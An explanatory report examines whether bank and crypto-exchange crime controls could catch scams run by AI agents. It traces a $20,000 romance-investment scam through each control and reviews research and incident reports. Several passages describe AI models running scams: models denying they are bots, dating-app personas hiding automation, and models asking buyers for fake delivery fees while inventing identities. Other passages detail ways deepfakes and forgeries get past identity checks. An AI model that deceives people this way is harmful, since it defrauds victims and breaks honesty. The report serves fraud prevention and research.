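# Could financial crime controls detect scams run by autonomous AI agents?

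## How do financial crime controls work, and what is an AI-run scam?

Financial crime controls are the checks that banks, payment firms and crypto exchanges run to protect customers from fraud and to keep criminal money out of the financial system. A firm verifies its customers' identities, screens their payments, monitors their accounts for unusual patterns and reports suspicious activity to the authorities. Blockchain analysts trace funds between addresses on public crypto ledgers. Most of these methods developed in response to scams that people ran by hand.

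An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, a messaging account or a wallet. In principle, a set of agents could find a scam's victims, talk to them, collect the money and move it on. A control is more likely to work against such a scam if it monitors victims and the movement of money than if it relies on the habits of human criminals.

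Estimates of scam losses vary widely. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a study of scam centres, cites a figure of more than $1 trillion for 2024, almost 1% of world output. *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a figure of $500 billion a year from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global anti-money-laundering standards. But FATF's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026), published nine months earlier, says total losses are impossible to quantify, which is probably the safest position of the three.

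### Fraud controls and anti-money-laundering controls

Fraud controls protect customers from loss and operate before or during a payment. When a customer enters a payment, the bank may compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, give the payment a risk score, show a warning, phone the customer or hold the transfer.

Anti-money-laundering controls come from a different legal duty, to look for the proceeds of crime and report them to the state. Firms first check the identity of anyone opening or using an account, a step often called KYC, for "know your customer". They then use transaction monitoring, the automated screening of account activity for patterns linked to crime. When the software raises an alert, a member of staff reviews it. If the reviewer still suspects crime, the firm sends a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) to the financial intelligence unit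 (FIU), the national body that receives and analyses these reports.

In the United States, the FIU is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN. FinCEN (2026) describes monitoring systems as a way to generate "highly useful information for law enforcement and national security agencies". FinCEN's *Dating or Defrauding* (2026) similarly argues that reports help investigators detect and prosecute investment scams that start as relationships. Neither purpose requires anyone to stop a payment, and a bank can file an accurate report weeks after the money has left.

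Fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering controls have started to overlap. FATF found that in a growing number of schemes, criminals plan the laundering from the outset, including the networks of borrowed and traded accounts they will use. Its revised standards require countries to set up rapid ways to suspend payments and freeze funds, so anti-money-laundering rules now include what looks like a fraud-prevention tool. Some banks and FIUs also use machine learning to look for signs of fraud in their transaction data. FATF (2026) reports that 156 jurisdictions, or 90% of those it has assessed, name fraud as a major money-laundering risk, which helps explain the overlap.

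### Following $20,000

Suppose a retired teacher in the United States gets a friendly message from a stranger. Over six weeks the stranger gains her trust, mentions some profits from crypto trading and helps her join a fake trading site. She sends $20,000. Scams like this are common. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports of suspected scams of this type, filed between September 2023 and the end of 2025 and covering about $12.7 billion of activity. The average was roughly $375,000 a report, so hers would be a small case.

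A scam like this has five stages: finding victims, winning their trust, taking payment, layering and cash-out. Layering means moving money through several accounts or assets to hide where it came from. Cash-out means turning the proceeds into money or goods that the operator can use. The operator is the person or group that starts the scam and profits from it, whether or not they do the work themselves.

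Financial firms see almost nothing of the first two stages, which take place on social media and messaging apps. Muncaster reported that FATF has therefore urged countries to target fraudulent advertising, malicious web domains and suspicious phone numbers as well as payments. Yet the time scammers spend befriending a victim strongly affects the size of the loss. Amerhauser and Goodwin observe that a personal connection lets criminal networks extract more money from a single person.

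The teacher's bank gets its first chance to spot the scam when she sells part of a retirement fund and moves the cash into her current account. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* treats this moment as an underused advantage, because a bank may see a customer raising money for a scam before it can prove that the final payment is fraudulent. Some victims also apply for loans or second mortgages, according to the news site The Record.

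She then logs in with her own password on her own phone and confirms the transfer herself, so a check for stolen credentials finds nothing wrong. This is authorised push payment fraud, in which the scammer deceives the victim into sending the money. The payment check is the control that can catch it. It may turn up a mismatched payee name or a high risk score, or prompt a phone call from the bank. The Record reported that banks told FinCEN they often detected schemes when a customer sent money to a crypto firm to buy digital assets, or wired it to a payee with links to scams. A victim who buys the crypto herself can send it straight to the scammer, with no second bank in between. The invented payment here takes a longer route so that it passes through more of the controls.

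The $20,000 lands in a mule account, which is an account in someone else's name or an invented one that receives scam money and passes it on. The teacher's savings are now the proceeds of crime, which the second bank's anti-money-laundering controls are meant to detect. That bank should have checked the account holder's identity when the account was opened, and it uses transaction monitoring to check later activity. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* gives two warning signs from FIUs that fit this case: rapid payments to a newly opened account, and withdrawals immediately after a deposit.

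The money goes from the mule account to a crypto exchange, where it is exchanged for stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The exchange runs its own identity checks and transaction monitoring, much as a bank does. If the coins moved to another exchange, a standard called the Travel Rule would require the first exchange to pass on the sender's and recipient's details. By July 2026, 83% of the jurisdictions that FATF (2026) surveyed had passed legislation for the rule, up from 73% in 2025, though many still struggle to turn their crypto laws into effective supervision.

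In this case the coins go to a self-hosted wallet, which whoever holds its keys controls directly. No company sits in between, so nobody checks identity or files a report. But the blockchain is a public and permanent record, and chain analytics, which traces funds on that record and links addresses to real entities, can follow the coins from wallet to wallet. The company that issues the stablecoin can often freeze it too. This matters because FATF found that most of the illicit activity identified on blockchains now involves stablecoins. FATF also described a financial conglomerate with links to criminal networks that was developing its own stablecoin to resist freezing.

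The operator eventually wants to spend the money. FinCEN noted that professional launderers send stablecoins to exchanges outside the United States. This adds another identity check, but its strictness depends on the exchange. The operator can also use underground banking, in which a broker takes in value in one country, a counterpart pays out from a local pool of money in another, and the two settle up later. Moonstone's *Underground banking becomes ‘money laundering as a service’* explains that investigators may then find no visible movement of money that corresponds to the movement of value.

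### How much of the work AI does

At the lowest level of automation, a person runs the scam and uses an AI model to draft messages, translate them or produce deepfakes, which are synthetic video, images or audio that imitate a real person. FATF describes criminals who persuaded a firm's chief financial officer to transfer $25 million by staging a video conference with deepfakes of senior executives. The deepfakes were sophisticated, but nothing in FATF's account suggests that software chose the target or planned the theft.

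In a more automated scam, AI runs some stages under human supervision. An agent might chat with a hundred victims while a worker reads the conversations and takes over when a victim is ready to pay. An agent might also move money between accounts while a launderer watches.

In an end-to-end AI scam, agents do every stage, from finding victims to moving the proceeds, with no person directing individual steps. How many of those stages agents can already manage is a separate question. The scam normally still has an operator, who set the goal, paid for the computing and expects the money. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime (GCFFC) brings together authorities, banks, technology firms and researchers. Its summit findings, *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), report that criminals now rent AI agents alongside fraud kits and laundering services. A customer who rents an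 agent is also an operator, and cash-out is for that customer's benefit because the agent has no use for what the money buys.

A bank sees only the account, the device and the payment, so the teacher's $20,000 could look much the same whether the confidant was a trafficked worker in Myanmar or software. Any difference would have to show up indirectly, in the number of such payments, how fast they move and how carefully someone has kept them from being linked.

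### Labour, delay and mistakes

The labour available to human criminals limits how many scams they can run. Six weeks of friendly conversation takes many hours of typing. In Myanmar alone, criminals force 120,000 people to carry out online scams, according to the FATF report that Muncaster covered. Scam centres also buy account creation, phishing and money laundering from specialists on online markets that FinCEN calls "guarantee marketplaces". This hiring leaves traces that investigators can pick up. The need for labour also limits how many suspicious payments reach a bank in a day, because only so many scams can run at once. Agents could raise that limit, though they would not by themselves supply more bank accounts to receive the payments.

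Delays on the scammers' side also help banks recover money. People sleep, wait for instructions and hand work over between shifts, and in the meantime the money may sit where a bank can still reach it. FATF regards the first 24 to 72 hours after a scam as critical for freezing funds, Muncaster reported, but the same article quotes Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, as saying that funds can leave an account in minutes. AI agents might make such fast cases more common. The response can also be slow whoever runs the scam, because a victim may take weeks to realise what has happened, and authorities have to work within legal procedures and across borders while, as FATF put it, "criminals act in real time".

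Scammers also make mistakes, such as using one device for accounts that supposedly belong to strangers, or connecting from an internet address that does not fit the customer's profile. FATF lists both among the signs that FIUs look for. It also describes a financial institution that grew suspicious of a company's transactions and asked for photographs of its premises. The institution's anti-counterfeiting system found that the background of the shopfront and interior strongly resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. It is not clear whether a careless person or an image generator caused the resemblance, so scams run without people may still contain such mistakes.

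Some features of a scam stay the same whoever runs it. The victim is still a person who has to find the money, may hesitate and may tell a relative. The blockchain still records transactions, and the operator still needs a way to cash out. Controls that rely on these features should hold up better against AI agents than controls that rely on criminals being short-staffed, slow or careless.

### FATF and its warning about agents

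The G7 countries founded FATF in 1989, and it now has 40 member countries and nine associated regional bodies, according to *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, an introduction from Mongolbank, Mongolia's central bank. FATF sets standards in 40 Recommendations, which more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to, and periodically assesses how well countries carry them out. It does not investigate crimes or take part in individual cases, and it cannot seize or confiscate money. It learns about new crimes largely from governments and invited experts, and its publications reach firms through national authorities. In *FATF Publications* (2026), for example, Singapore's Ministry of Law passed two FATF reports on to the dealers it regulates.

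One of those reports was a "horizon scan" on AI and deepfakes, a survey of future risks that grew out of a roundtable in June 2025. FATF (2025) approved it that October and published it in December. The scan covers AI agents, which FATF defines as autonomous systems that can make decisions and act without human intervention. Under the heading "Potential risks (known-unknowns)", FATF raises the prospect of fully automated laundering pipelines that agents operate with minimal human oversight. Such agents may be able to find weak points across the financial system, reroute transactions in real time and adapt to the controls they encounter. This part of the scan is a forecast, and its wording is conditional throughout.

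The scan then describes four scenarios. In one, criminals use generative and agentic AI to produce false paperwork that makes layering look like ordinary business. In another, a professional launderer builds a set of agents that make purchases, deposits and small transfers through a series of accounts. In the third, AI recruits and manages mules and uses gambling platforms to move money through hundreds of their accounts. In the fourth, AI advises on evading sanctions. FATF introduces the scenarios as "including several drawn from real-world cases" but doesn't say which, so nobody can cite the scan as proof that any particular one has happened. The mule scheme, which involves millions of dollars a month, reads most like a real case, but that is a guess from the phrasing.

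The cases that FATF presents as real are mostly about deepfakes. They include the $25 million video conference, a romance-scam call centre and a fake news broadcast that promoted shares in a fraudulent firm. None involves an autonomous agent. The four scenarios deal with laundering and sanctions evasion, and none has agents finding victims and winning their trust. The scan therefore includes the separate parts of an end-to-end AI scam, but doesn't describe a complete one even as a scenario.

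FATF's later work offers some evidence for the laundering half of the forecast. Its September 2026 study of underground banking drew on evidence from more than 50 jurisdictions, and FATF (2026) lists AI-based tools among the technologies these networks have adopted. According to Moonstone, some jurisdictions reported automated functions that route funds through mule accounts, manage those accounts or generate transactions that resemble legitimate activity. Ordinary scripts can do some of this, so the finding is stronger evidence of automation than of AI agents. In July 2026, FATF had described the misuse of AI in crypto crime as growing at scale, but the examples it highlighted were deepfakes, synthetic identities and AI-enabled recruitment scams.

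## How much of a scam can AI agents run without people?

AI agents can already do most of the talking in a scam. In April 2026, AI personas on a network of dating apps were chatting with at least 25,000 people. In an experiment published that November, eight of ten widely available models ran a simple marketplace scam when asked. There is much less evidence that agents can carry out the later stages. In the operations that researchers and AI companies have described, people still made the video calls, took over when large sums were at stake and laundered the money. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a scam in which agents did everything from first contact to cash-out.

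### Finding victims

Sending opening messages is repetitive work, and scam operations have begun to automate it. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance baiting, the kind of scam that caught the teacher. Most of the insiders were low-level workers who had survived trafficking. Workers said they sent "wrong number" texts or set up dating profiles, then used the first few conversations to find out a target's age, job, family background and investment experience. They dropped anyone who seemed poor or sceptical.

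Thirty-four of the interviews, from late 2024 and 2025, covered AI. All 34 interviewees reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish drafts, translate messages or suggest replies based on the chat history. Fewer than 35% described anything closer to automation, such as generating many versions of an opening text or using a model to help one worker answer several victims at once.

AI companies have reported similar cases. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a group, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers, including one that belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The texts led to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts seemed to be discussing their investments. The scammers had produced the whole discussion in advance and translated it from Chinese in a single block. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025)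 describes a member of a Russian-language hacking forum who used Claude to sort through data stolen from infected computers and profile the owners based on the websites they visited.

The security vendor Trend Micro found a more automated example, in which one man promoted a crypto token alongside a campaign of conspiracy-themed political posts. His scripts called Google's Gemini to write the posts in character, but a person had still designed the campaign and chosen its audience. None of these accounts describes an agent that picked its own targets and approached them unprompted, though current models could probably do every part of that job.

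### Winning trust

Most of the labour in romance baiting is conversation. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of them worked on first contact and trust-building, largely from scripts. The other 13% handled management, technical work, the final extraction of money and laundering. A single division is a rough guide to an industry, but the insiders agreed that low-level workers chatted with victims and handed them to senior staff once trust was secure.

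To test whether software could do the low-level job, the researchers built an agent on two models of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and had it chat with volunteers over WhatsApp. Each volunteer had two partners, one human and one AI, and believed both were people. The partners followed a seven-day plan drawn from real scam playbooks, but kept the relationship platonic. The agent summarised each day's chat for later reference, imitated the pace and small errors of someone texting, and sent a message when the conversation went quiet. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

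Twenty-two people finished the study. They gave the AI partner higher trust scores than the human partner (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if people trusted both equally). Most also wrote far more to the AI, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human.

Those percentages work out at roughly ten people against four. Ten out of 22 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 65%. The comparison between partners is also uncertain. Every volunteer received both requests, so the comparison depends on the people who agreed to one and not the other. If nobody agreed only to the human's request, a gap of six people would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If one person did, the figure rises to about 7%, above the 5% that researchers usually accept.

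The human partners were also university employees with six hours of training, so the result does not show that the agent can outperform professional scammers. The humans recommended a puzzle app while the agent recommended a productivity app, and one app may have been more appealing. The researchers had told volunteers to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the agent did not have to get strangers to reply. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending $20,000.

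The sample was only 22 people, but that is enough to show that an agent can keep up a week of conversation, even one built on models that are now long out of date. Nearly all the participants who had doubts talked themselves out of them. One asked outright about AI and believed the denial. When the researchers revealed that one partner was software, 20 of the 22 picked the right one, so the signs were probably there for anyone who had a reason to look. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent's instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked them direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model ever admitted to being an AI.

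Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a far larger case. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and run most of the profiles on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. That is around 94 messages per person and almost 170,000 a day. A worker sending one message a minute for a 12-hour shift would send 720, so the same output would have required more than 230 workers a day.

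The studio had instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to move each user through a fixed series of conversational stages. Other software tracked which users were becoming suspicious. Matching and messaging used up a quota that users paid in-app coins to refill, so just keeping people talking was enough to bring in money.

About one in four profiles belonged to a real person, a gig worker recruited by the studio to do what Claude could not. This was mainly making live video calls and following users back on social media, which both helped convince users that the app was genuine. The studio paid these workers per message, call and follow. Even their messages were partly automated, since a smaller model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

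A year earlier, Anthropic had reported on a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that wrote romance-scam messages for its customers to send. On three-quarters of the dating profiles, by contrast, the model messaged victims with no person in between. The apps are good evidence that agents can hold deceptive conversations on a large scale. They are weaker evidence about the teacher's kind of scam, because the users came to the apps themselves and paid through in-app purchases, and Anthropic gives no figure for what they lost.

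### Getting the victim to pay

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) traces work on agents that can ask for money to 2024, when Fang, Bowman and Kang made voice agents that carried out common phone scams from start to finish. In 2025, Badhe showed that an agent could conduct a full scam call even when its underlying model would have refused if asked openly. Those projects tested what agents could do, while Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, wanted to know whether ordinary hosted models would run a scam if simply told to.

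Squire chose a small and very common scam. A seller on a site such as Facebook Marketplace offers free patio furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The fee was $70, or $35 now and $35 on delivery if the buyer hesitated. Squire's instructions to the seller never used the word "scam" and contained no jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safety training). Ten models each played the seller in 30 conversations with each of four types of buyer, 1,200 conversations in all, and the same model played the buyer. Squire then labelled each conversation by what happened to the buyer's money, and two people checked samples of the labels.

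The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. Eight of the models went along with the task in almost every conversation. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations, and Meta's Muse Spark stopped to warn the buyer in nearly half of its own. Of the conversations without a refusal or warning, 73% ended in payment. The type of buyer made little difference, except for the last type.

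| Buyer | What it took to get a payment | Conversations in which the seller went along | Paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Somewhere to send the money | 255 | 227 (89%) |
| Progressive | Also a delivery date within a day or two and steady terms | 260 | 227 (87%) |
| Cautious | Also some reassurance, such as paying half now | 253 | 233 (92%) |
| Guarded | Somewhere to send the money and a sign of a real, findable person, such as a phone number or full name | 236 | 50 (21%) |

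The 21% for guarded buyers is an average across models that behaved very differently. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 nearly always conceded payment on delivery, which removes the fraud. Two other models stuck to their terms, and the buyer usually left. Another three models often invented an identity. Moonshot's Kimi K3 made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations and received payment in all 16. But Squire had told both sides that phone calls were impossible, so no buyer could call the number to check it.

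Safety training had an uneven effect. Squire could read the reasoning of most of the sellers, and she found 472 conversations in which the seller had identified the exchange as a possible scam. The buyer still paid in 133 of them. In one, Claude Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although there was no furniture to deliver. Grok's refusals protect nobody if a scammer can switch to a model that complies, so the most willing models matter more than the average.

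The 61% is not an estimate of how many people would pay, because Squire wrote the buyers to want the furniture, told them what would persuade them and let them know they were in a simulation. The same model also played both seller and buyer, so it is impossible to tell whether the seller was persuasive or the buyer was gullible. Some buyers also behaved in ways that no person would. When Muse Spark, as the seller, stopped to warn a buyer about scams, the buyer sometimes dismissed the warning as an attempt to hijack its instructions. In three conversations, the seller then went back to its pitch and the buyer paid.

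Squire also tested nothing beyond the conversation. A working scam needs a listing, an account that survives the marketplace's moderation and a way to receive and move the money. The experiment is strong evidence that models will ask for the money, but it did not test whether they could collect it.

Getting large sums from victims may take different skills from chatting with them. Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said that compounds gave the final stage of a romance-baiting scam to their most skilled staff, who coaxed victims into larger deposits and answered their objections. A mistake at that point could waste weeks of conversation. The researchers expected people to keep this job even after software took over the chatting.

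### Moving the money

The insiders considered laundering, like the final extraction, too important to delegate. They made this judgement about risk between 2022 and 2025, and it does not show that agents could not launder the money.

Legitimate agents already move money on their own. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that handle payments, describes agents that control their own crypto wallets or payment credentials and make transactions without continuous human oversight. Its examples include OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents that can manage a crypto portfolio and trade on blockchains. Such an agent can also send stablecoins from one self-hosted wallet to another, so it could probably make the transfers needed for layering on a blockchain. Moving money through banks and exchanges is harder to automate because someone must have passed an identity check to open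 each account.

There is little evidence that criminals use agents this way. TRM Labs, which sells blockchain-tracing tools, has warned that hackers are designing AI agents to automate laundering, according to the technology news site DIGIT, but the warning includes no named case. FATF's findings on underground banking may reflect ordinary scripts rather than agents. There is even less evidence of agents handling cash-out. Nobody seems to have published an example of an agent turning scam proceeds into spendable money for an operator, with or without human help.

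### What scam labour costs

Scam operations still hire people to chat. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a network, probably based around the Cambodian town of Poipet, that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. Its staff used ChatGPT to create personas, write and translate messages, and forge documents such as passports and legal notices. They also used it to make social media advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas. Other ChatGPT conversations recorded workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some mentioned what looked like detention and escape attempts. From the scammers' messages, OpenAI estimated that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though it could not verify the losses.

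The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that a group with access to ChatGPT would go to this trouble because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through an API. An API is the metered connection that lets other software use the model.

Squire's costs make that hard to believe now, at least for short conversations. Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents for each payment obtained, and a real scammer would pay only for the seller's side. A six-week conversation is far longer, and each message would cost more because the model has to reread what came before. But even a conversation that cost a thousand times as much as one of Squire's would cost only about $15, and the teacher lost $20,000. The interviews are also at least a year older than the experiment. Compound operators may have other reasons to keep their workers, though. They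 have already paid for the buildings and the protection, their existing method is very profitable, and Gressel and colleagues suggest that some syndicates may not be able to reorganise quickly.

Payment data also suggests that scams rely on human labour. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a US Senate committee that payments into romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the Chinese New Year holiday since about 2022. Burns Koven, head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, which sells blockchain data and tracing software, used the pattern to argue that people in East and Southeast Asia play an important part in these scams. American victims do not generally have that week off, so the drop must come from the criminals' side. If agents took over the conversations, the drop should start to shrink, unless the people laundering the money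 still took the holiday.

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises banks, estimates that agents able to run scams from end to end could cut the cost by 90% or more and at least double the number of successful scams and frauds. It gives no method for either figure. Together, the figures imply that successful scams would not increase in proportion to the fall in cost, which seems right, since scammers would still need victims with money and accounts to receive it. BCG also wrote that current models "cannot do this quite yet" and that scams lasting days or weeks were one to two years away. The dating apps suggest that AI can already handle the conversations in such scams.

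### What counts as an "AI-enabled" scam

Estimates of how much AI adds to scam revenue depend heavily on what counts as an AI scam. The best-known figure comes from Chainalysis. Burns Koven testified that scams with links to AI vendors took in an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for other scams. The AI-linked scams also received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others.

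A "link" means a payment visible on a blockchain from a scam to one of a group of Chinese vendors that sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models, often through Telegram. A scam that paid for its AI by card, or used a free account, falls into the comparison group. The compound workers who told Gressel and colleagues about their daily use of ChatGPT would therefore count as working without AI, unless their bosses had also paid one of these vendors in crypto. So Chainalysis is comparing scams that paid these vendors in crypto with all other scams, many of which probably use AI too.

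Those buyers are likely to be bigger and better organised to begin with. The same testimony says that scams using phishing kits, ready-made packages for building fake websites, are 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams. For scams that buy social media accounts in bulk, the multiple is 238. A phishing kit could not plausibly multiply a given scam's takings by 688, so the multiples seem mostly to reflect the fact that large operations buy tools. Part of the 4.5 multiple for AI may be a real effect, but the data cannot show how much.

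*INTERPOL Warns of Escalating Global Financial Fraud Threat* (Apostol, 2026) reports INTERPOL's finding that AI-enhanced scams are more than four times as profitable as traditional ones. Chainalysis's figure is for revenue rather than profit, but the two are close enough that they may share a source, so it would be unwise to treat them as independent confirmation.

None of these figures measures autonomy, because a scam with one deepfaked video call and a scam that agents run for weeks would both count as AI-enabled. OpenAI's 2025 report is more useful, although it covers only the company's own users. In most of the scam activity that OpenAI had disrupted that year, scammers used AI within existing methods, typically for translation, messages and social media content. They often pasted in what appeared to be a target's message and asked ChatGPT for a reply.

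### Why there is no recorded end-to-end case

The "end-to-end fraud supply chain" in Anthropic's 2025 report combined the work of separate criminals, who had used AI to profile victims, check stolen cards, write romance-scam messages and create false identities. No single operation did all of this. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud* (2026) covered a New York case in which prosecutors charged three people who had allegedly targeted businesses around the world, using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers.

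The lack of a recorded case is weak evidence that none has happened, because nobody is in a good position to record one. An AI company can see the conversation with the victim but usually loses sight of the money once it reaches a bank or a wallet, while a bank or blockchain analyst can see the money but not the conversation. To establish that agents carried out every stage, an investigator would have to link the conversation to the money, probably across several countries, and then show that no person had directed the steps in between.

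AI companies would have no record of many scams, because an operator can run a downloadable model on private hardware, where no provider keeps logs. The WhatsApp experiment suggests that most victims will never learn what they were talking to, so they can't reliably report it either. The best-documented cases tend to come from arrests, raids and interviews with former workers, which favour scams that involve many people. A scam run by one operator without staff has no workers to be rescued from a compound and few people who could inform on it.

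Publication is also slow. The dating apps were active in April 2026, and Anthropic described them that September. A fully automated scam that began this autumn might not appear in any report until well into 2027.

However, none of the money launderers, managers, AI specialists and ordinary workers Gressel and colleagues spoke to reported an operation that agents ran from end to end. These people had good reason to know, and some were building the tools, so their accounts make it fairly likely that such scams were rare or absent in Southeast Asian compounds up to 2025. The accounts are less informative about small groups elsewhere or models released since. According to the newsletter This Week in Fintech, the security firm Sysdig says it has documented a ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out by itself. Ransomware victims know they have been attacked and can hand over their computer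 logs, so an autonomous agent is much easier to spot there than in a scam that involves friendly messages and an ordinary bank transfer.

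## Can banks and exchanges tell who or what controls an account?

A good identity check gives a bank or crypto exchange reasonable confidence that a real person with real documents opened an account, but very little information about who controls it a month later. The mule account that receives the teacher's $20,000 could belong to a real person who passed every check honestly and then rented out the login. Banks also look for signs that a stranger or software has taken over an account, but those signs are becoming less useful as honest customers let AI agents act for them.

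### Checks when an account opens

Someone who opens an account online usually photographs a passport or driving licence, takes a selfie and enters personal details. The firm, or a specialist company working for it, then runs up to four checks.

The document check looks for signs of forgery, such as a wrong font or an edited photograph, and works only if the forger has left some. The face match compares the selfie with the photograph on the document. The liveness test looks for evidence that the camera is filming a living person rather than a photograph, a mask or a recording. Passive liveness tests analyse the image alone, while active ones require the applicant to perform an action, such as turning their head. A database check compares the name, address and date of birth with existing records, on the assumption that an invented person will have none.

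*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) explains that these systems usually treat an applicant as the rightful owner of a document if the face match and the liveness test both succeed. A live deepfake can pass both tests by giving the applicant a moving version of the face on a stolen document.

Synthetic identities are more of a problem for the database check. FinCEN (2024) uses the term for a mixture of real and fake personal details that passes for a person. FATF reports that criminals in one jurisdiction merged victims' details with suspects', opened bank accounts and got past facial recognition. Since some of the details are real, a database may well return a match.

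An AI agent that fills in the form still has to supply a convincing document and face, because none of these checks relies on the applicant being slow or short of staff. But it could make far more attempts than a person could.

### How well the checks perform

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, and face matching did best. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* says that 1,632 volunteers used ordinary smartphones in that part of the test. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of the 16 systems met every minimum threshold and five met a stricter set of goals.

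The document check did worst. DHS tested it with identity documents from Maryland and California and with forgeries that one of its own laboratories helped supply. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries. The liveness results, reported in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, fell between the best and worst.

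| Check | Systems tested | Systems that met the minimum threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Face match | 16 | 10, on all measures |
| Document check | 7 | 2, for forgeries accepted |
| Active liveness test | 6 | 3, for fake faces accepted |
| Passive liveness test | 12 | 1, for fake faces accepted |

Products that do the same job varied widely in accuracy. One document checker rejected fewer than 1% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of forgeries. The best passive liveness test accepted 1.7% of fake faces, rejected fewer than 0.5% of real ones, and took 2.3 seconds. One active test accepted no fakes but rejected about 6% of real people. A bank's protection therefore depends heavily on which product it has bought, but DHS published the results without naming the products.

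These error rates apply to a single attempt. A checker that accepts 13.8% of forgeries would let through about one in seven. If the applicant also had to pass a liveness test that accepts 3.3% of fakes, and the two checks failed independently, about one application in 220 would succeed. Software could submit that many applications far more easily than a person could. But each would need a fresh identity, and a firm that limits repeat attempts or notices similarities between applications could stop most of them early.

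DHS's liveness results also cover only presentation attacks, in which someone puts a fake in front of the camera. They leave out deepfake video fed into the system as data instead of being shown to the camera. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that the international standard for testing presentation attacks doesn't cover this either, so a product can do well on the standard test and still be vulnerable to it.

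Firc and colleagues, most of them at Brno University of Technology, tested an existing deepfake detector on 108 sessions recorded by six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used live face-swapping software to look like someone else in the other 72. In each session they sat still for two seconds and then followed a random series of prompts, such as turning their head. While they sat still, the detector gave a randomly chosen face-swapped session a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one 87.8% of the time. This rose to 98.8% while they followed the prompts, even though the detector had not been trained on either of the two face-swapping tools.

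The complete system missed two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. These rates are rough estimates, because two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from under 1% to about 10%, and all the sessions came from the same six people. One type of prompt made one tool's fakes harder to detect than they were when the volunteer sat still, so firms need to keep testing their prompts against current software.

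Volunteers also took longer to satisfy a prompt with a swapped face, at a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds as themselves. Some of the difference was processing time, which faster computers could reduce.

In every attack in the Brno test, a live person sat in front of the camera and software copied their movements onto another face. The test did not cover an end-to-end AI scam, in which software would also have to generate the movements. The dating-app studio that Anthropic investigated was still paying people to make live video calls in April 2026, which suggests that convincing live video without a person was either difficult or not worth the cost.

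AI may also matter less to document forgery than publicity about deepfakes suggests. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) concludes that underground sellers of fake documents seem to rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing, with generative AI playing a minor role. If so, the poor results for document checks are mostly due to a problem that predates generative AI.

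Good test data is hard to get because identity documents are sensitive. *IDSPACE* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier US government study that had to recruit 3,991 people to photograph their own documents and faces. Xie and colleagues instead built software that generates artificial documents for testing, and released 359,240 of them. They also report that about 1.75 million of the roughly 4.6 million suspicious activity reports FinCEN received in fiscal year 2023 related to identity fraud.

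### FinCEN's warning signs

FinCEN issued an alert on deepfakes in November 2024, after banks and other firms reported a growing number of suspected cases. Criminals had opened mule accounts with identities that firms suspected were AI-generated, and had used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds, including authorised push payment fraud.

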